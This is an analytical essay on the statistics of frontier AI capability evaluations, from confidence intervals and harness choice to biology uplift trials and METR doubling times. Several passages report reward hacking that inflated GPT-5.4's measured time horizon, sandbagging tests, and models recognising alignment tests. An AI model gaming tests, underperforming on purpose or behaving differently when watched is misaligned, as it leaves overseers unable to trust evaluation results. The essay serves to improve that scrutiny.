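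If the models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For scores of 83 and 87, it is 5 points. The second model's lead is therefore 4 points, give or take 10, and the data are compatible with the first model being better.

Both models usually answer the same questions, which allows a more precise comparison. Hard questions lower both scores and easy ones raise both, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the variation caused by the choice of questions. The remaining uncertainty comes from the questions on which the models disagree. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, both models get the same 82 right and the same 12 wrong, the first model alone gets one right, and the second alone gets five. Comparing the models question by question reduces the margin of error on the second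 model's 4-point lead from 10 points to about 5.

That still isn't enough to show that one model is more able. Even if the second model had correctly answered every question the first did and four more, all four disagreements would favor the same model one time in eight if the two were equally able. With 500 questions and the same pattern of answers, the paired interval would run from about 2 to 6 points, while the interval from a comparison of separate sets would still include zero. Readers can check such a calculation only if the developer publishes the number of disagreements in each direction or the results for each question.

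If a model report makes 40 comparisons between equally able models, an average of two will show a false difference at the usual 5% significance level. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) handles this by listing its primary tests, correcting them for multiple comparisons, and labelling its other analyses as exploratory. A developer could document the same steps in a paragraph.

### Accuracy on the test and accuracy on similar questions

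If the model with 83 correct answers took the same 100-question test ten times and got the same 83 right every time, there would be no uncertainty about its performance on those questions. The repeated runs would not reduce the uncertainty about its performance on other questions of that kind.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. NIST published the paper in February as NIST AI 800-3. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, some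 pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer that reports "a significant improvement" therefore has to specify which kind of accuracy improved.

Generalized accuracy is normally the relevant measure for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because an attacker won't ask the exact questions in the test. But its uncertainty interval is calculated as if the questions were drawn at random from a larger population, and designers seldom choose them that way. If they wrote only questions that a machine can grade easily, the interval applies only to other easily graded questions.

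Keller and colleagues also demonstrate generalized linear mixed models, an established technique in other fields that few AI evaluators use. The simplest version gives each AI model an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and relates them to the probability p of a correct answer:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d.

An AI model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. Fitting the equation to many answers shows whether a high score comes from a strong model or an easy test. The fit requires repeated runs or several AI models, because a single wrong answer could be due to a hard question or bad luck.

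Keller and colleagues tried the approach on 22 models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those of simpler methods, with narrower intervals. But it relies on extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check and should disclose.

Estimates of question difficulty are useful in themselves. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how the models did. A label such as "expert-level" in a model report is therefore weak evidence that a question is hard for an AI system. Unusual difficulty can also help evaluators find faulty questions.

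Statistical mixed models can also distinguish kinds of inconsistency that an average doesn't show. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the tables, they tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. On the fallacies, their results on a given question varied more between attempts, but their accuracy varied less from question to question. If these were steps in a dangerous task, a user could get past the erratic failures by asking again, but not the consistent ones.

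### Repeated runs and related questions

Running a test again reduces the uncertainty from erratic answers but leaves the choice of questions untouched. Let B be the variance between questions, W the average variance within a question, n the number of questions and k the number of runs. The standard error of the average score is then

√((B + W/k) / n).

If B is 0.20 and W is 0.05 on the 33-question test with an average of 50%, the margin is 17 points for one run and 15 points for ten runs. A tester who treated the 330 answers from ten runs as separate questions would claim a margin of only 5 points. STREAM requires the number of runs for full credit, but that number helps a reader only if the developer also explains how they used it in the calculation.

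Even a few runs can be informative. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a statistical method that, from five trials per task, closely tracked results based on 80. It also applies the method to different wordings of a prompt, which shows how sensitive a score is to phrasing. Testers still need to repeat runs when they set the model's randomness to zero. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that answers may still vary with how the provider's computers process requests.

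Related questions cause a similar error. If a test has 120 questions in 24 groups of five, each about a single document, a model that misreads one document may fail all five questions about it. With a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the 120 questions provide as much information as 40 independent ones, and the margin of error for a score near 50% grows from 9 percentage points to 15. The developer should state the number of groups and calculate the uncertainty across groups.

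### The conditions behind a score

All these intervals hold the test conditions fixed. This table lists the conditions that a reader needs most.

| Condition | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, test date, and the company serving it | A provider may shorten the text a model can handle or compress the model |
| Safeguards | On or off, any attempts to bypass them, and the number of refusals | A refusal says little about what the model could have done |
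| Tools | The surrounding software, and the internet access that the logs confirm | Tools can make an otherwise impossible task feasible |
| Computing budget | Reasoning effort, tokens, time and cost | A score may still be rising when the budget runs out |
| Attempts | Tries per task, and whether the score is an average, a best result or any success | Repeated tries can turn a rare success into a likely one |
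| Grader | Person or model, version, instructions, and agreement with human experts | A small grading error can distort a low score |

The date of a test can matter as much as the date of the document. Anthropic published its latest risk report on 14 August 2026, but the report covers only the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web. Corrections also need dates. The card for Claude Mythos Preview opens with a changelog, and one entry clarifies that a capability index in the card is Anthropic's internal version, not the public leaderboard.

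Developers should check the test conditions they report against their logs, since a test may not run as planned and a report based only on the plan would then be inaccurate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* criticises Anthropic for an evaluation in which its AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times. The company noticed only during a later review, which it began after events at OpenAI.

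The number of attempts per task can change the meaning of a result. Suppose two models each succeed on 10% of attempts. One always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, so it still solves 10% when given 20 attempts per task. The other has a one-in-ten chance on every task, so with 20 attempts it solves 88% of them at least once. Grader errors can also distort a result. If 10% of a model's answers are right, and the grader accepts all of them along with one in ten of the wrong answers, the score will be 19%, almost double the true rate. A confidence interval will not account for this error.

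### One model, two scores

A harness is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and controls what happens after a mistake. A model might score 60% on a cyber test with the standard harness testers use for every model, and 90% on the same day with a harness designed by its developer, which is better at keeping useful information available to the model during a long task.

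Both scores are correct. The 60% is the right figure for comparing the model with others on the standard harness, but the 90% is better evidence of what the model can do with suitable software. If a chart compared the 90% with an older model's standard score, part of the apparent gain would come from the harness.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends choosing the harness according to the claim being made. To show what a system can do under strong elicitation, evaluators should use the best credible setup and explain why a capable user might have it. To compare systems, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use the same harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. To claim that safeguards are strong enough, they should test them with the strongest attack the relevant adversary could credibly mount and state the attack's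 budget.

OpenAI stands to gain from this advice, since harnesses that suit its models raise their scores. The advice is still sound for dangerous capabilities, because attackers can build harnesses too, and a stripped-down test would underestimate what they could do with a model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges when the harness preserved relevant information as a task grew longer. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run at least one baseline for its models through Codex, its coding tool, which resembles what users are likely to have.

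Token budgets also need to be recorded carefully. OpenAI's playbook cites cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with performance still rising at the highest budget. Such a result describes the model at that budget, and OpenAI says evaluators should not present it as a ceiling. The playbook's 59% figure needs to be labeled as either a relative increase or a percentage-point increase. From a starting score of 20%, it could mean a new score of about 32% in the first case or 79% in the second.

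OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost per success. If an attempt costs $10 and one in fifty works, a success costs about $500 on average. Comparing that cost with the attacker's resources may show that a 2% success rate is less reassuring than it looks.

### When a score misleads

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in the October 2024 entry of its scaling policy's public change log that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including taking the best of several answers and prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) similarly said it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the model's sabotage capabilities. Such a caveat is more useful when the developer names the techniques it left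 out and says whether the score was still improving when testing stopped, because a score that was still improving is a lower bound.

**Contamination** occurs when test questions, answers or close variants reach a model's training data, or when the model can look them up during the test. The score may then measure memory or search. A report can state whether the questions were public, when the designers published them, whether the model had internet access, and whether it could reproduce details of the tasks before solving them. ISED recommends keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the public and private questions. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that scores 85% on the public questions and 65% on the private ones may have seen the public ones. In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme that withholds its datasets from developers to prevent contamination,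 according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

**Reward hacking** means getting credit through a shortcut in the task or scoring, without showing the ability being tested. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI cites, the model's time horizon was initially estimated at roughly 13 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from reward hacking. A good report gives both estimates, the number of disqualified runs and the rule for disqualifying them, so that readers who find the rule too strict or too lenient can see how much the result depends on it.

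The developer should also count faulty tasks and refusals. A capable model can fail a task because a file is missing, the marking rule is unfair, or a safeguard stops it from answering. If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks and refuses 40, its score is 30% of all tasks but 50% of those it attempted. Neither figure shows how it would have done on the 40 it refused, so the developer should report refusals separately.

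**Deliberate underperformance**, or sandbagging, is harder to document because the evidence is indirect. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would do worse when high scores might lead developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. The scores are reassuring, but the model may have performed honestly because it recognised that its honesty was being tested. Readers need both results to judge how much the scores should reassure them.

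Developers can also search test transcripts for signs of sandbagging. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts on a scale from 0 to 10, according to *Sandbagging*, a third-party summary of the system card. Of these, 403 came from the final model on non-biological tasks and 597 from a variant less prone to refusals on biological ones. Reporting the sample size lets readers estimate how common sandbagging could be even if a review finds no cases. If a review of 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts found none, the true rate would probably be below about 3 in 1,000, assuming the grader recognises every case. The developer therefore also has to report how well the grader did on known examples.

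**Evaluation awareness**, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model seem less capable or better behaved than it is in ordinary use. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe and that current measures of this are imperfect. The company is making its tests more realistic, partly by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts. It also plans to keep gathering evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring after deployment.

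Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's view that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines the company's alignment assessments. He argues that it undermines them far more if the model is dangerously misaligned. His objection is strong, because a well-behaved model and a misaligned one that recognises the test could produce the same good result. The objection applies most directly to tests of behaviour. On a capability test, a high score earned without shortcuts is still evidence of ability even if the model knew it was being tested, but a low score is harder to trust.

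A report can state what the testers counted as a sign of awareness, how often that sign appeared in each condition, and how scores differed between runs with and without it. The count alone can mislead. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same third-party summary, reports that Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6 in an automated audit. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. Without that explanation, a reader could easily mistake the increase for a 30% rise in awareness.

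## From a test score to a claim about danger

A developer can measure a score precisely, record every test condition and still draw the wrong conclusion about danger. The score only describes how the model did on some questions. The danger depends on who would use the model, what they would try to do and what other obstacles they would face.

Suppose a developer finds that a model outscores virologists on a written test about failed experiments, and concludes that the model makes an attack more likely. The developer has made three inferences, each resting on assumptions it can state in a sentence or two, as in the invented examples on the right.

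| Inference | What it assumes | How a developer could state it |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to an ability | The questions call for the same skill as real troubleshooting, and the testers drew out the model's best work | "Each question describes a failed experiment. In a laboratory, the user would first have to notice the failure and describe it." |
| From the ability to usefulness | The actor in the threat model can get the advice despite the safeguards, recognise mistakes in it and carry it out | "We assume a user with an undergraduate science degree. We have not tested whether such users can spot the model's errors." |
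| From usefulness to risk | The actor lacks this skill in particular and could manage the rest of the attack | "Our advisers consider troubleshooting a major obstacle. We have not assessed how hard it would be to obtain materials." |

Inferring risk from a test score can overstate or understate the risk because the chances of completing each step of an attack multiply. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, and AI raises the chance of completing each from 50% to 70%. The chance of completing all five rises from 3% to 17%, more than fivefold. But if the attack also has a sixth step that AI doesn't help with and that succeeds 1% of the time, the overall chance rises only from 0.03% to 0.17%. A developer that reports uplift on one step therefore has to explain what it assumes about the others.

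### What the questions measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the usual doubt is whether a model that answers questions about a task could also do the task or help someone else do it.

The Virology Capabilities Test is a good example, because o3's progress did not show in its easier format. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, reports that the leading model scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering within their own areas. That score matches o3's in the harder format, so newer models may well do better. METR (2026) reports that o3 beat 94% of the virologists.

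The experts' average of 22% is better than it sounds, because each question had four to ten statements and a guesser would succeed at most one time in 15. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues.

The result is good evidence that o3 answers such questions better than virologists do under the test's rules, but weaker evidence that o3 is better at troubleshooting. In a laboratory, a virologist can look at the cells, ask a colleague and run the experiment again, none of which the test allows.

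OpenAI raised a related doubt in November 2026 in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks. The company thinks benchmarks built from charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work, in which experiments fail and observations conflict. A model that reads published figures well could still misread a blurry photograph of a half-failed experiment.

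Poor construct validity can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. Zhang and colleagues point out that many benchmarks allow only one answer to one prompt, but an attacker could question several models for hours and check their answers against each other.

The most direct check would be to test whether models with higher scores also help people more with the real task. That would require comparable trials of several models, which nobody seems to have published for laboratory biology. Until someone does, a developer can at least list the differences between the test and the task and estimate which way each one biases the result.

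### Why failing an easy test proves more than passing it

A rule-out threshold is a score, fixed in advance, below which a test result counts as strong evidence that a capability is absent. A rule-in threshold is a score above which the result counts as strong evidence that the capability is present. Many tests can support only one of these thresholds.

McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting that has only a rule-out threshold. The threshold is 60%, the average score of science undergraduates. Answering the questions is probably much easier than helping someone with a real experiment, so a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model can't give expert-level help. A higher score is only weak evidence that it can, and calls for further tests. The developer in the example also admits that about 30% of the questions focus on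 techniques that most attackers probably wouldn't use.

This example uses invented probabilities to show how large the asymmetry can be. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability, and testers give it either an easy test or a hard one.

| Test | Chance of passing with the ability | Chance of passing without it | Probability of the ability after a pass | Probability of the ability after a fail |
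|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 50% | 66% | 4% |
| Hard | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |

Failing the easy test lowers the probability that a model has the ability from 50% to 4%. Passing raises it only to 66%, because half of the models without the ability also pass. Passing the hard test is strong evidence that a model has the ability, but failing it is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

A low score is such strong evidence only if the testers got the model's best performance. If poor prompting, refusals or sandbagging made a capable model fail the easy test 20% of the time instead of 2%, the probability that a model is capable after it fails would be 29%. A developer that rules out a capability should therefore document especially carefully how it elicited the model's performance.

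Easy tests also stop being useful as models improve. Reed and colleagues describe expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk, and o3 exceeded it in virology, scoring about twice the expert average. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists other tasks on which AI agents have beaten the median expert, including designing DNA fragments and evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. A model that passes such tests may still be of little use to an attacker, but developers can no longer use the tests to show this. They need harder tests, or trials that measure what people achieve with the model's help.

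### When novices tried it in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group had only internet access, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off.

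Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teacher, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from assessed the results.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

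This doesn't show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is so wide because the trial had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. But the tasks proved much harder, and only 6.6% of the internet group finished. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. To detect that effect with 90% power, the researchers would have needed roughly 450 people in each group, about six times as many as they had.

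Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This estimate is for a single typical task, whereas the earlier interval, which has the same upper end, is for the whole sequence. The analysis was chosen after the fact, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it suggests that those models probably gave novices some help and probably didn't multiply their success by three or more.

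Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. A writer could alarm readers by quoting only the last two figures, or reassure them by quoting only the 5.2% and 6.6%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, reports both the lack of a significant advantage on the core tasks and the positive trend.

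Even with a larger sample, the trial couldn't establish safety or danger, because its conditions differed from those of a real attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and both would make a real attempt harder. But they also had only four hours of training with AI and no specialised software, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of the same models. The trial also provides no evidence about trained biologists. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

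### Larger gains on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with models of the same period. They gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do entirely on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63–6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI also scored higher than the experts.

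The two studies' results probably differ partly because the models could do much of the computer work themselves, often outscoring the novices they were helping. A novice could therefore show a large uplift by copying the model's answers, whereas someone in a laboratory still has to grow the cells. Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed considered purely on-screen tasks a highly dubious substitute for realistic routes to a weapon.

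The study's sample was also small and unusual. Ten people without science backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between AI and internet only, and 47 with science backgrounds did the coding tasks. Some participants had experience testing language models. The result is good evidence that AI helps with planning and analysis, but 4.16 would be a misleading estimate of how much AI increases the chance of making a pathogen.

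The laboratory participants may have got less from the models than a more skilled user would. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have used photographs to diagnose problems. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more frequent use alone might not have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

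### How quickly the laboratory result ages

If the novices failed because nobody can learn laboratory skills from text, better models won't change the result much. If they failed because the models gave bad advice, the result could become outdated as soon as the advice improves.

There is now good evidence that bad advice was at least part of the problem. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, November 2026) presents a reanalysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found that the 2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. The trial also gives reason to doubt that hands-on skill was the main barrier. Researchers had expected growing cells to depend heavily on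 such skill, but more than half of the internet group grew them without a teacher.

However, the reanalysis compares the quality of advice, and better advice may not lead to more successes. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to be public yet. Anyone who cites the 2025 trial as evidence about a current model should therefore give the date of the models tested and explain why the result should still apply.

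Even a clear finding of uplift would not show how much the risk increases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* includes estimates from specialists and from superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. They expected that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double. An explicit estimate is useful, but the forecasters' record on the trial itself is a reason for caution. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, far more than actually did.

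### What an uplift study should report

STREAM's preliminary advice on uplift studies covers the comparison group, which needs a careful description because many search engines now include AI answers. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network. In an exit survey, four people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change any conclusions. In a laboratory, one participant may also cause another to fail by contaminating shared equipment, so researchers should report any notable cases and how they prevented contamination.

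Researchers should define "novice" and describe how they recruited participants. In Hong and colleagues' trial, a novice had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half of the participants came from biological fields, so the results may not apply to people who have never studied biology. McCaslin and colleagues warn that AI company staff may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that people with security clearances may know far more about the subject.

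Researchers should also disclose how they motivated participants, since a real attacker may be very persistent. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were hourly staff with no performance incentives, which gave them little reason to cheat but perhaps also less reason to try hard.

The report should describe the AI group's models, safeguards and tools, as well as the participants' previous experience and any training they received. Training only that group can distort the result if the training also teaches them some biology. Hong and colleagues avoided this by giving all participants the same training before dividing them into groups.

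Finally, researchers should state the smallest effect that the study could reliably detect, so that readers aren't wrongly reassured when a weak study finds no effect. They should also disclose any changes to the study plan. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for producing the virus after the trial ended, but before they knew which participants were in which group. They explain why, so readers can judge whether the change matters. They also disclose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the study and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

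### Acting on "cannot rule out"

When a model passes the easy tests and a trial gives an unclear result, a developer may conclude only that it can't rule out a capability. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High in its Preparedness Framework. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

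In August, OpenAI described the limits of its evidence about Astra, and in September it assigned the model to a category. Readers need to know what happened in the 25 days between the two statements to interpret the change. New test results or better elicitation would be evidence that Astra was more capable than OpenAI had been able to show in August. If OpenAI had only decided to stop waiting for proof, the change would reflect its caution and add no new information about the model.

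Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 5 require different kinds of evidence. The company can justify treating the model as having CB-1 capabilities, those that help people with basic training, as a precaution if its tests don't rule them out. But to support its finding that Opus 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, it needs evidence that the model lacks the relevant capabilities. If Anthropic relies on tasks such as designing RNA sequences, the model's failure would strongly support that finding only if the tasks are easier than a leading specialist's work. If the model did well, the finding would depend on expert judgment about the parts of that work that the tasks leave out.

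The case for acting on "cannot rule out" is that a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose that restricting a model would do 1 unit of harm, but would prevent 50 units if the model had a dangerous capability. The restrictions would be worthwhile whenever the probability of that capability was above 2%, even if it was most likely absent. Waiting for better evidence also has a downside. Developers kept releasing new models between August 2025, when Hong and colleagues finished their trial, and the following February, when they published it.

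The objection to saying that a danger can't be ruled out is that no result could prove the statement wrong. A developer with poor tests can always say it truthfully, and poorer tests rule out even less. Arguing from the severity of the possible harm makes this problem worse, because almost any probability justifies restrictions if the imagined harm is large enough. Those restrictions may block legitimate researchers, and repeated warnings without evidence may lead people to ignore a justified one.

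Reassuring statements can be just as empty. Someone reporting the laboratory trial could truthfully write both "we found no significant uplift" and "we cannot rule out that AI more than doubles success". Neither is informative unless the reader knows how large an effect the trial could have detected.

The objection is right about a bare "cannot rule out", but a developer can make the statement testable by specifying what would have ruled the capability out. Here is an invented example for cybersecurity:

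> Before testing, we agreed to rule the capability out if the model broke into none of 60 well-defended test systems, with 20 attempts at each. It broke into two. We will review our restrictions in three months, or sooner if an outside tester finds that both successes came from flaws in the test.

A reader can now dispute the choice of systems, the number of attempts or the conclusion. Even if 60 out of 60 attempts had failed, the true success rate on similar systems could have been nearly 5%, so the developer should also explain why it would have accepted that much uncertainty.

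For biological risk, McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a rule, which raises a model's risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions. One condition is scoring above the expert average on two or more benchmarks, and another is raising novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. Such a rule can be wrong, but outsiders can check it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, for instance, a fivefold uplift would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to 33%, a gain of only 26 points. The model would have missed the 30-point condition, even though forecasters linked an uplift of that size to a doubled likelihood of an outbreak. For tasks that few people complete, a developer should set its threshold as a ratio as well as in percentage points.

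## When test results show that capabilities are growing

A developer can use a good threshold to judge whether its current model is dangerous, but it needs a trend to judge how soon a later model might become dangerous. A trend claim compares at least two tests, and anything that changed between them can be mistaken for a change in the models.

Suppose the developer of Larch 2, the invented baking model, announces that its models' score has risen from 55% to 71% in a year. Both scores could be accurate even if the models are no better at baking. The developer may have dropped some hard questions, switched on web search, or compared last year's cheapest model with this year's most expensive one.

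### What a measured trend needs

The simplest precaution is to give every model the same tasks. Sometimes testers have to replace tasks that are faulty, too easy or no longer secret, and they then need to run some of the same models on both the old and new sets and publish both scores. If Larch 1 scores 55% on the old tasks and 62% on the new ones, and a later model scores 71% on the new ones, seven points of the 16-point rise came from the change in tasks.

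Elicitation has to be comparable across test dates too. If testers use the best tools available at each date instead of the same harness and token budget throughout, their results reflect changes in models, tools and spending combined, and they should say so.

Testers also need a rule for choosing models, preferably one fixed in advance. A common rule is to count only models that set a record when they came out, which gives the trend at the frontier. Without a rule, a developer could leave out a disappointing release. They need to justify the time window too, because a start date just before a burst of progress makes growth look fast. The trend also needs its own error range, because the growth rate can be very uncertain even when it is calculated from two sound scores.

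The tasks need a wide enough range of difficulty to measure both the weakest and the strongest models. If every task is too hard for the early models, scores stay near zero even as the models improve, and then capability seems to jump. Near the maximum, scores flatten because few tasks are left to solve. Testers can check for both problems by reporting how many tasks no model solved and how many every model solved.

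### Calculating a doubling time

Percentage scores can't go above 100, but METR's time horizon is a length of task and can keep doubling. An exponential trend in the time horizon has the form

log₂ H(t) = a + t/d,

where H(t) is the horizon at time t, a is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon at the start, and d is the doubling time. Whenever t grows by d, the right-hand side grows by one and the horizon doubles. For two models, the doubling time is therefore

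d = (t₂ − t₁) / log₂(H₂ / H₁).

In January 2026, METR (2026) published a table of time horizons at a 50% success rate. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That is about 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Starting from that model instead gives 2.4 doublings in 273 days, or one every 113 days.

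A later starting point gives a faster growth rate partly because capabilities improved little in 2023. METR's table includes a second version of GPT-4, from November of that year, with a time horizon of 3.6 minutes. The two versions are almost equally capable, but starting from the second instead of the first shortens the doubling time from 151 days to 116.

The doubling time calculated from two models' time horizons can be very uncertain because each horizon has a wide error range. METR's 95% confidence interval is 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. If the true horizons were 106 and 170 minutes, the doubling time would be about 400 days. If they were 32 and 729 minutes, it would be about 60 days.

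This range is too wide, because it assumes that both estimates are far off in opposite directions. If the two errors were independent, combining them on the logarithmic scale would give a range of roughly 70 to 260 days. But the errors are partly shared, since both models attempted the same tasks, which should narrow the range further. Suppose METR overestimated the time people need for every task by 50%. Both horizons would be 50% too long, but their ratio would still be right. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes a in the formula but not d. Testers can account for shared errors by redrawing the tasks at random many times and recalculating all the horizons and the trend for each draw.

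### How METR's trend changed

METR's January release gives three doubling times, each for a different window. The last column converts them into growth per year.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 times |

Writers can correctly cite METR for capabilities doubling every six or seven months (196 days) or every three (89 days), depending on which fit they use. The fit from 2023 has a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. That interval excludes 196 days, which is decent evidence that growth sped up. METR's comparison gives no interval for the fit from 2024, which produced the 89-day figure from less data, so that figure deserves more caution than it usually gets.

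METR had also just expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to different testing software. It re-estimated 14 of its 33 models and published the old and new results side by side. The estimated time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models were largely the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, and GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. Without these comparisons, a reader who saw the doubling time fall could easily have concluded that AI progress had just accelerated.

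On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in how it estimates horizons. It fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%. METR (2026) explains that the procedure had penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A doubling time measured over a short period is more sensitive to an error in the latest model's horizon. If the correction had lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and no others, the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have risen from 113 days to 130, but the doubling time since GPT-4 would have risen only from 151 to 159.

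### Running out of hard tasks

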